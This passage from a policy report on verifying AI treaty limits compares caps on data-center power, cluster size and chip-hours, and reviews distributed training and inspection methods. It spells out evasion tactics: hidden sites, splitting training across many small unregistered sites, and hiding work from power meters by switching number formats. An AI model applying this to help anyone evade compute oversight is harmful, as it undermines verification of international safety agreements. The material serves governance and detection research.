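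The heat is harder to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered putting 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, where they would need 150 to 200 megawatts. The warming of the water depends on how much of it flows past:

**temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)**

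If a 200-megawatt site is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through the top 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so satellites would probably miss the heat. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to notice.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a data center in a sealed steel capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which is impossible in a sealed capsule, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment. Building the site would also attract attention, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need.

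Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be an easier hiding place. The equipment could arrive in normal shipments, and technicians could come and go unnoticed. A large factory that already has cooling towers and a constant electricity load would hide a 10-megawatt cluster far better than a small building with no other reason to have either. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

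Finding such a site would probably require a visit. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious places. It also suggests comparing buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. For small sites it relies more on whistleblowers and on records of who has held each chip, which would require the registry that a power cap was supposed to avoid.

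### More computing from the same power

Chips perform more operations per unit of electricity with each generation, so a fixed cap on power allows more computing every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how quickly this happens at one site. Each building there has the same IT power, but newer buildings hold newer chips:

| Building | Opening | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Per megawatt |
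|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

In September 2026 the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt, which is 2.7 times the 2026 figure. The projection is uncertain because, as of May 2026, Google had not started construction of the last two buildings, and Epoch AI had to guess which chips they would contain.

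A cap at the present 237 megawatts would stop Google from adding the last two buildings but not from installing new chips in the existing three. If Google refitted those three with the chips projected for the fifth, they would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as now and more than all five buildings would hold without a cap.

Better chips also make small sites more capable. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 6,900 H100s. At the computing power per megawatt projected for the fifth Omaha building, it would support about 51,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the reference cluster's 90-day training run in under 18 days. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find will therefore hold increasing amounts of computing power, even if image quality doesn't decline.

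Across the industry, efficiency has grown more slowly than at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the long-run rate for leading chips at a doubling every two years in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart use a higher figure, about 60 percent a year. To keep the permitted computing power constant, a treaty would have to reduce the cap each year by

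**yearly cut = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + yearly gain in efficiency)**

which is 29 percent for a gain of 40 percent, and 38 percent for a gain of 60 percent. After five years, a cap that started at 100 megawatts would be down to 19 megawatts in the first case and 9.5 in the second. If the parties left it at 100, it would allow 5.4 or 10.5 times as much computing as at the start.

Such a schedule would be hard on owners who kept their old chips. The 40 percent applies to the best new chips, and an installed H100 does not become more efficient. Its owner would have to switch off 29 percent of the fleet every year or keep buying replacements, which a treaty meant to slow AI should not encourage. The parties could tie the cuts to the average efficiency of the chips in use, but they would then have to know which chips each country had, and with that information they could cap H100-equivalents directly.

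A fixed cap would still slow growth considerably. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold per year. With efficiency also improving by 40 percent per year, the largest site's computing power grows about 3.2-fold per year. If the site's power capacity were frozen, its computing power would grow only 1.4-fold per year.

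### What the electricity is used for

Electricity use alone doesn't distinguish AI from cloud storage, video streaming or cryptocurrency. Power per rack is a better sign. Checking it requires looking inside the building, though the liquid cooling that AI racks need often leaves traces outside.

Observers can't tell from a building's substation or cooling towers whether it is being used for training or inference, since it can switch between them without changing either. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is renting a site, let alone what it is running. Detailed measurements of power inside a site can help inspectors check what its owner has declared, but a cap in megawatts depends only on the site's total power.

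A power cap is therefore less closely related to dangerous models than a cap on AI chips, which at least leaves out ordinary computers. A power cap on each site is also easy to get around. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, a site just under 50 megawatts could hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days at the reference cluster's utilization, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. An owner who wanted more computing could build several such sites. A cap on the national total would prevent this, because every site would count toward it.

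### Laws and bills that count megawatts

Several American measures from 2026 use megawatts to restrict data centers, mostly for reasons other than AI risk. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the pause applies to construction and expansion, and lasts until the state has studied the effects on energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

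New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June. It defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of at least 1 megawatt, adds renewable-energy and labor requirements at 5 megawatts, and treats a site as large from 20 megawatts. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to the governor in early December. Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for research, which makes sense for a policy about grids and water but would be a serious gap in a limit on AI development.

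By July, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction.

The main exception is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. Its sponsors describe it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill cites warnings of human extinction and concerns about jobs, electricity bills and the environment (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). It would halt data-center construction until Congress passes laws that, among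 other things, require the government to approve AI products before their release.

The bill covers a site above 20 megawatts if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its equipment with liquid. This combination would exclude many ordinary data centers. The bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power, but doesn't define the phrase. Connected or adjacent sites under common ownership count as one, so an owner could not stay under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings, but could still do so by putting the buildings on separate campuses.

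The bill would also prohibit upgrades to existing data centers, so an owner could not replace old chips with faster ones that use the same power. That would close the gap that the Omaha figures reveal. New York's pause applies only to projects that need new state permits, so it would probably not stop such a replacement. When the federal bill's sponsors announced it, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

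All of these measures restrict individual projects, and none caps a state's or the country's total megawatts. The US-Chinese cap that Continuations proposes comes closer to a treaty limit and is meant to slow AI. But it counts only the gigawatts of new data centers, so both countries could keep putting faster chips into existing ones.

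## Capping clusters: when separate chips count as one machine

A cluster limit restricts how many chips can work together on one task, not how many a party owns. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 H100s. One keeps them in a single cluster, which could repeat the reference cluster's 90-day run in nine days. The other spreads them over 1,000 unconnected sites of 100 chips, and each site would need almost 25 years for the same run. Both countries could still offer much the same chatbots, because one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. A cluster limit can therefore restrict large training runs while leaving most ordinary services alone, which a cap on the total stock can't do.

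Deciding which chips count as connected is difficult. If any connection counted, the world's AI chips would form a single cluster, because the internet links almost every data center. An owner could halve a cluster's counted size by moving half the chips next door if only cables within one building counted. Connections are also easier to change than chips, since a new cable or a software update may be enough.

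### Three definitions

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required a cluster to be reported if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so the speed threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 51,000 at 8 bits. The Commerce Department's proposed rule for carrying out the order set the network threshold at 300 Gbit/s, according to Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI.

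MIRI's draft treaty makes the conditions alternatives. Chips that together exceed 16 H100s in speed or memory form a "covered chip cluster" if any one of these is true:

- they share a site;
- the connections between separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count, but two would not, because they only reach the limit of 16 chips without exceeding it. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would also need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most that the treaty allows for one training run. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside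 a data center.

The third definition comes from a US export rule of November 2026 on rented chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export law did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to export such chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

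A significant volume means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. Just 86 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, little more than one rack of 72, would exceed it. The threshold applies to a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

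| | 2023 executive order | MIRI's draft treaty | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10^20 operations per second (51,000 to 101,000 H100s) | Over 16 H100s in speed or memory | Over 12,000,000 TPP (758 H100s) |
| Same site | Required | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s, also required | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, enough by itself | No figure |
| Joint work across sites | Irrelevant | Enough by itself | Counts if the data centers are "linked" |
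| What is counted | All the machines | All the chips | Access by listed countries' companies |
| Consequence | Report to the government | Registration and monitoring | Export license |

MIRI's 25 Gbit/s limit covers the sum of all connections, which makes it harder to apply than a limit on each one. Three hundred small sites with ordinary 0.1 Gbit/s connections have a total of 30 Gbit/s, so the limit would catch a large secret network of such sites. But it would also catch 300 unrelated offices if inspectors added up all their internet lines. The treaty would have to specify which connections to count.

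### Two buildings, a cloud region and ten data centers

Two buildings 10 kilometers apart, joined by fast optical fiber and holding 60,000 H100s each, would together exceed the executive order's speed threshold, counted at 16 bits. Neither would have had to report, because the order applied the threshold to each data center separately and neither exceeds it alone. Under MIRI's treaty the distance doesn't matter, since each building has far more than 16 H100s and must register on its own. Distance would matter for two offices with ten H100s each and an ordinary internet connection, which would form a cluster only if they worked on the same task.

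Under the November rule, if a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of two data centers, neither site reaches the threshold alone, but together they do, with a TPP of about 15.8 million. The license requirement depends on whether the sites are linked. If the definition requires all three of its elements, an operator could argue that two sites training one model are not linked because neither replicates the other's data.

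Suppose a cloud company rents 50,000 H100s in one region to 500 customers, 100 each. MIRI's treaty would cover the whole region, although no customer has a large cluster. The executive order also counted chips regardless of who used them, so the company would have had to report a region with 120,000 H100s in one data center even if each customer rented only a few. The November rule instead depends on who rents the chips. If the chips rented by all the Chinese companies in the region count together, seven companies with 100 H100s each stay below the threshold and eight exceed it. If each company's chips count separately, every company is far below the threshold.

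Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the listed countries separate from their other computing. It considers the threshold and how sites are added up key issues for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027. The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive, so a one-time check at the border isn't enough. But the threshold measures computing speed, not how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it, yet gets more computing than one who rents 7,000 for a month and exceeds it.

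The hardest case is one customer who rents 100 H100s in each of ten data centers. The executive order would not have covered this arrangement. MIRI's treaty would cover each site because of its size, and its clause on joint work would still make the sites a cluster if each had only ten chips. Under the November rule, ten data centers that a cloud company runs as one service are probably linked. If ten unrelated companies own them, the customer's software may be the only link, and no owner knows how many chips the customer rents in total.

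*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting work among cloud companies in this way to splitting a bank deposit to avoid reporting rules. Detecting split workloads could require a combination of customer identity checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into the chips, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which describes work on these methods as preliminary.

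### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

All three definitions assume that training a large model requires chips that are close together or have fast connections. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they average their corrections to the parameters so that all the copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026) notes that the chips go through each step together and exchange so much data that, without careful design, communication limits the speed of training.

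A rough formula shows how much the connection matters:

**exchange time per step = size of the correction ÷ (connection speed × compression × steps between exchanges)**

For a model with 70 billion parameters, a correction of two bytes per parameter is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. The following times are for sending it once over a single connection. Real clusters use many connections at once, so the comparison between rows is more meaningful than the exact times.

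| Connection | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 20 steps, compressed 150-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s, common in data centers | 2.8 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s, MIRI's limit | 45 seconds | 0.015 seconds |
| 0.1 Gbit/s, ordinary internet | 3.1 hours | 3.7 seconds |

An internet connection is too slow for ordinary training because it adds a three-hour wait after each step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps. If the chips exchange data rarely and compress it, the same connection adds about as much delay per step, on average, as a data-center link does in ordinary training.

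The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites average their changes. A later version exchanges part of the model at a time while training continues, so chips wait less. The version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets sites with different chips proceed at their own pace. In the paper's simulations with two and eight data centers, this version needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training.

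These savings can make the model worse. While the sites work separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the average of several good copies can be worse than any of them. Rahman compares this to two hikers descending parallel valleys: the point midway between them may be on the hill. The loss grows with the number of sites but shrinks for larger models, whose copies tend to change in more similar ways. Exchanging data less often and compressing it add smaller losses, which Rahman puts at 2 to 10 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

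### The largest runs so far

The largest known training run over ordinary internet connections is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of what MIRI's treaty would allow. The reference cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the same run's operations in a day and a half. Meta's Llama 3.1, an openly released model from 2024, took about 80 times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

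| Run | Parameters | Training operations | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | About 6 × 10^22 | Internet |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Not stated | 2 to 5 Gbit/s between four US regions |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Still in progress in March 2026 | Internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet |

The figure for INTELLECT-1 is based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and the trillion tokens its developers trained it on.

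The measured losses from slow connections are small so far. The chips in the Covenant run spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, and 146-fold compression caused almost no loss of quality, according to Rahman. The model matched Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size after training on substantially less text. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data and methods since then could have made up for the losses.

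The test of Decoupled DiLoCo is a cleaner comparison but used a smaller model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and matched the quality of training in a single data center on standard benchmarks. Neither result shows how well the methods would work for a leading model trained across hundreds of sites.

### What MIRI's model predicts

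Rahman built a simulator to estimate this. It assumes an evader who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, uses 0.1 Gbit/s internet connections and trains for up to two years. Under today's conditions, nobody would want to train for much more than four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake the longer one, but a treaty that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile.

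| Operations, after losses from spreading out | Sites | Share of the computing that counts | Single-cluster run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

In the last row, each pair of sites shares one copy of the model. This raises the fraction of computing that counts but requires much more communication.

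The model would be worse than its number of training operations suggests because a small site can hold only a small model. The evader has to train it on far more text than is efficient, and each additional operation improves it less. A model trained this way with 10^26 operations would be only about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 2.1 × 10^25. The reference cluster, which would cost about $500 million at Rahman's prices, exceeds that in its 90-day run. The evader would therefore spend more than seven times as much over two years for a somewhat worse model. Rahman considers the quality estimate too pessimistic in milder cases, since developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

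These results led MIRI to add its memory ceiling, which it expected to nearly double an evader's cost and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, gives the same fivefold increase in sites but a cost increase of roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 operations. The ceiling reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader must then train a smaller model or split each copy across several sites, which slows training.

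The ceiling helps most between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, where evaders would otherwise prefer chips with a lot of memory. At either end of that range, the cheapest arrangement in Rahman's results already uses sites with no more memory than 16 H100s, so the ceiling would not change the cost.

All of these numbers are extrapolations. Rahman based the main loss estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the evader has unlimited good training text and that no site reports late. But it generally assumes that the methods get worse beyond the tested range, and the Covenant run did better than several of its original assumptions predicted. The cost estimates for the largest runs could easily be far off. The finding that two small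 sites could exceed 10^24 operations is much safer, because it requires little extrapolation and the Covenant run has already come within a factor of about two of that total.

### How long a cluster limit can hold

The clause on network speed is already failing. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a run of 10^25 operations costs $13 million with 1 Gbit/s connections, $31 million with 0.1 Gbit/s and $119 million with 0.03 Gbit/s. The cost jumps to $2.8 billion only at 0.01 Gbit/s. To stop such training by limiting bandwidth, a treaty would have to restrict connections to well below the average US household download speed of 0.31 Gbit/s, which Rahman rejects as impractical. MIRI's 25 Gbit/s threshold still covers a conventional cluster spread over several buildings, but it does nothing against training methods that exchange data rarely.

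A high size threshold combined with a one-site rule isn't much better. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s could be split among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Under the executive order's definition, each site would have had at most a tenth of the reportable speed. The developer wouldn't need to hide anything, and large companies would lose little efficiency because they can afford fast private fiber between their sites. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Epoch AI judged it feasible to connect 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber for a single training run.

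MIRI's clause on joint work covers every way chips can work together, however slow the connection, but inspectors then have to prove what the chips were doing. Someone who finds 16 H100s in a rented office can't easily show that they belong to a larger network. In practice, the low size threshold is the main deterrent, because it makes evasion expensive and requires more sites, with more suppliers and staff who might report it. However, satellites can't find sites this small.

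Progress in training methods will reduce this cost. INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, a little over a year later, used eight times as many operations. If that pace continued, training over the internet would reach 10^25 operations in about 2028. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and neither project was trying to hide or to keep its sites small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the detectability of leading training runs could erode within a decade, but the growth between these two runs suggests it may happen sooner.

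The memory ceiling may also weaken. It relies on each site having to hold a full copy of the model or lose much efficiency by dividing it. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method that avoids sending the whole model and reduces the memory each processor needs. The method was used to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, with results comparable to central training. The model is tiny by current standards, but the method addresses the memory bottleneck that MIRI's ceiling depends on.

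Spreading out a training run increases the number of AI chips it needs. The 4,706 sites in Rahman's largest example would contain about 75,000 H100s, roughly 19 times as many as a single cluster would need for the same operations in the same time. A registry that tracks most chips would have a good chance of revealing that so many were missing. The most skeptical view, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to a critic named Mueller, therefore goes too far in claiming that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all computing infrastructure.

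Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and chips that report their location, although a state could shield its own program from whistleblowers. Another proposal would let chips communicate at high speed only with an approved set of others. Rahman expects this to block spread-out training, but that isn't obvious, since the newer methods need so little bandwidth.

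A cluster limit without a chip registry is therefore already a poor barrier to runs of 10^24 operations, and within a few years it may stop being a serious barrier to runs of 10^25. A registry could keep a low limit useful for longer, because each attempt to stay below it would require more chips and more people. Even then, the limit would not stop a government that had hidden enough chips before the registry began.

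## Capping chip-hours

A cap on chip-hours limits how much chips work, not how many a party owns or how it connects them. A company could keep 100,000 H100s, for example, but use them for no more than 70 million hours a year in total. The budget adds up the time each chip spends in use, weighted by the chip's speed:

**H100-hours = hours in use × H100-equivalents per chip, added up over all chips**

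A treaty also has to specify which limit each chip-hour counts against. It could be the limit for a company, a country or a purpose, such as training. If a developer rents the reference cluster of 10,000 H100s for a 90-day run, the treaty could count the 21.6 million H100-hours against the developer's limit instead of the limit for the cloud company that owns the chips.

Nobody has to scrap or sell hardware to comply with a chip-hour budget, so governments could lift it as easily as they imposed it. Developers also gain nothing by splitting a project into smaller runs, because ten runs of 10^25 operations use as many chip-hours as one run of 10^26. They could still divide the chip-hours among several companies, so a single budget has to cover all companies under common control.

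### What an hour buys

At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 H100s. With other chips or software, the same number of hours can yield far more or far fewer operations:

| Chip and number format | Utilization | 70 million hours, all chips counted equally | 70 million H100-hours |
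|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 16-bit | 40% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell (GB200), 8-bit | 40% | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 40% | 1.8 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

If a treaty counted all chips equally, an owner who replaced H100s with Rubins could perform almost nine times as many 8-bit operations in the same number of chip-hours. Converting each chip's hours to those of a reference chip removes most of that difference, but the number of operations per chip-hour still depends on number format and utilization.

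Even so, the number of chip-hours sets an upper limit on operations. At 100 percent utilization, which no real run reaches, 70 million H100-hours would yield 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits or 5 × 10^26 at 8 bits. Inspectors can calculate that limit without knowing anything about the developer's software.

### Counting the hours

Cloud companies already keep many of the necessary records, because they normally bill by the chip-hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors review their bills, usage data and logs of which chips each customer received. Customers that exceed a set number of chip-hours per quarter would get an audit that measures their use in operations. Cloud companies would also have to share information, since a customer could divide its work among several of them. Such audits need no new technology, but they depend on honest records.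 If a developer owns its data center, there is no outside supplier whose bills an auditor could use to check its records.

Inspectors could also meter chip-hours directly. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to protect it. Hours are much easier to count than operations because the meter only has to show that a chip was working, not how fast.

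In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra work an owner could hide from a perfect power meter. On an A100, the chip Nvidia made before the H100, they found the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. An owner can do the declared work with numbers that take little energy to multiply and use the saved energy for hidden operations. In one test, a chip that used about a fifth of its capacity for declared work also performed hidden operations equal to 41 percent of its capacity, without using more energy than an honest run could have.

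The theoretical maximum was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 because the hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. Under much stricter conditions, the maximum fell to 6 percent. However, those conditions required inspectors to be able to observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for that is ready to use.

Hiding extra work on a chip that is visibly busy is a serious problem for a cap on operations but a small one for a cap on total chip-hours, because the full hour counts toward the cap whatever else the chip does. Hidden work matters much more if the treaty counts only training hours.

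### Recognizing training

Several experiments in 2026 tried to recognize training without looking at the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Its program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine chip models, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised workloads. An owner with full control of the hardware could also falsify the readings, so the method needs tamper-proof counters, which don't exist yet.

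A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded the current during idling and ordinary inference. A program then flagged any current that didn't fit those patterns. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched its declaration.

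The weak point is the initial recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the program missed every instance of one kind of disguised training and gave no sign of failing. The trial also used a single chip and a model of only 168 million parameters, so it provides little evidence about a cluster of thousands of chips.

One meter for a whole data center would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Training on many chips alternates between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a program tracking this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs. The best disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 percent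 of five-minute observations, but the program still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent, so an evader would get less training from the same number of hidden chip-hours. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

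Network monitoring can show whether the results of undeclared work leave a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of all data entering or leaving. An auditor would later pick fingerprints at random and have the owner produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the owner had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The device is still a design, and it would not detect hidden work whose results stayed in the building.

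### Accounting for the hours

Inspectors who know how many hours a site used still need to check the owner's explanation. Baker and colleagues compare the metered hours with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

**hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × expected utilization)**

Suppose the meters show 90 million H100-hours and the owner declares one training run of 10^26 operations. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilization, the run accounts for about 70 million hours. The other 20 million would be enough for a secret run of the reference cluster's size, but an honest owner whose chips reached only 31 percent utilization would show the same gap. Inspectors could avoid falsely accusing that owner by assuming lower utilization, but this would let cheaters hide more chip-hours. Even if inspectors assume 40 percent, an owner who secretly reaches 50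 percent has about 14 million hours free for other work.

To check that the declared run took place, inspectors could repeat parts of it on a computer that both sides trust. The results may differ slightly even if the owner is honest, because computers round floating-point additions, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get a different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that a simple comparison of outputs is therefore not enough. For inference, Baker and colleagues propose whole-number arithmetic and fixed settings, which would make exact repetition possible. For training, inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a cheater might exploit that tolerance.

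None of these methods is reliable enough alone. Baker and colleagues therefore combine six largely independent layers, all of which a cheater would have to defeat: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that more physical access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology.

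### Shavit's snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known scheme for checking what chips were used for. At occasional random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory and store the copy's hash where the chip's owner can't change it. The owner would keep the full copy and a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

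Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen chips, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner would have to show which training run produced the copy of the model behind each hash. Inspectors would test that explanation by repeating short segments of the run, starting from one intermediate version of the model and checking that the result is close to the next version. Only the trusted computer would handle the model and data, which would protect the developer's secrets.

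A large run leaves traces on many chips, so inspectors need to check only a few. When the run lasts as long as the inspection period, Shavit's formula for the chance of catching it reduces to

**chance = 1 − (1 − share of chips used × chance that a chip saved a copy)^(chips inspected)**

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, which gives a chip that trains for 30 days a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one. If an owner of 100,000 chips uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors have to check 24 chips for a 90 percent chance of catching it. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, they have to check 242.

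The scheme guarantees this probability only for runs of at least twice the permitted size. A copy from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. To catch smaller violations, inspectors have to use a lower threshold and check more chips.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find any training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The estimate assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. The stock had probably reached about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, which would raise the number of inspectors needed to about 325. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so this would still be a modest organization, though it would also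 need a complete register of chips.

The technical requirements are harder to meet than the staffing. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Researchers have fooled early versions of the test that repeats training segments, and Shavit left designing a secure version as an open problem. Some chips do other work, such as climate modeling, and would need an exemption until inspectors can reliably tell that work from training.

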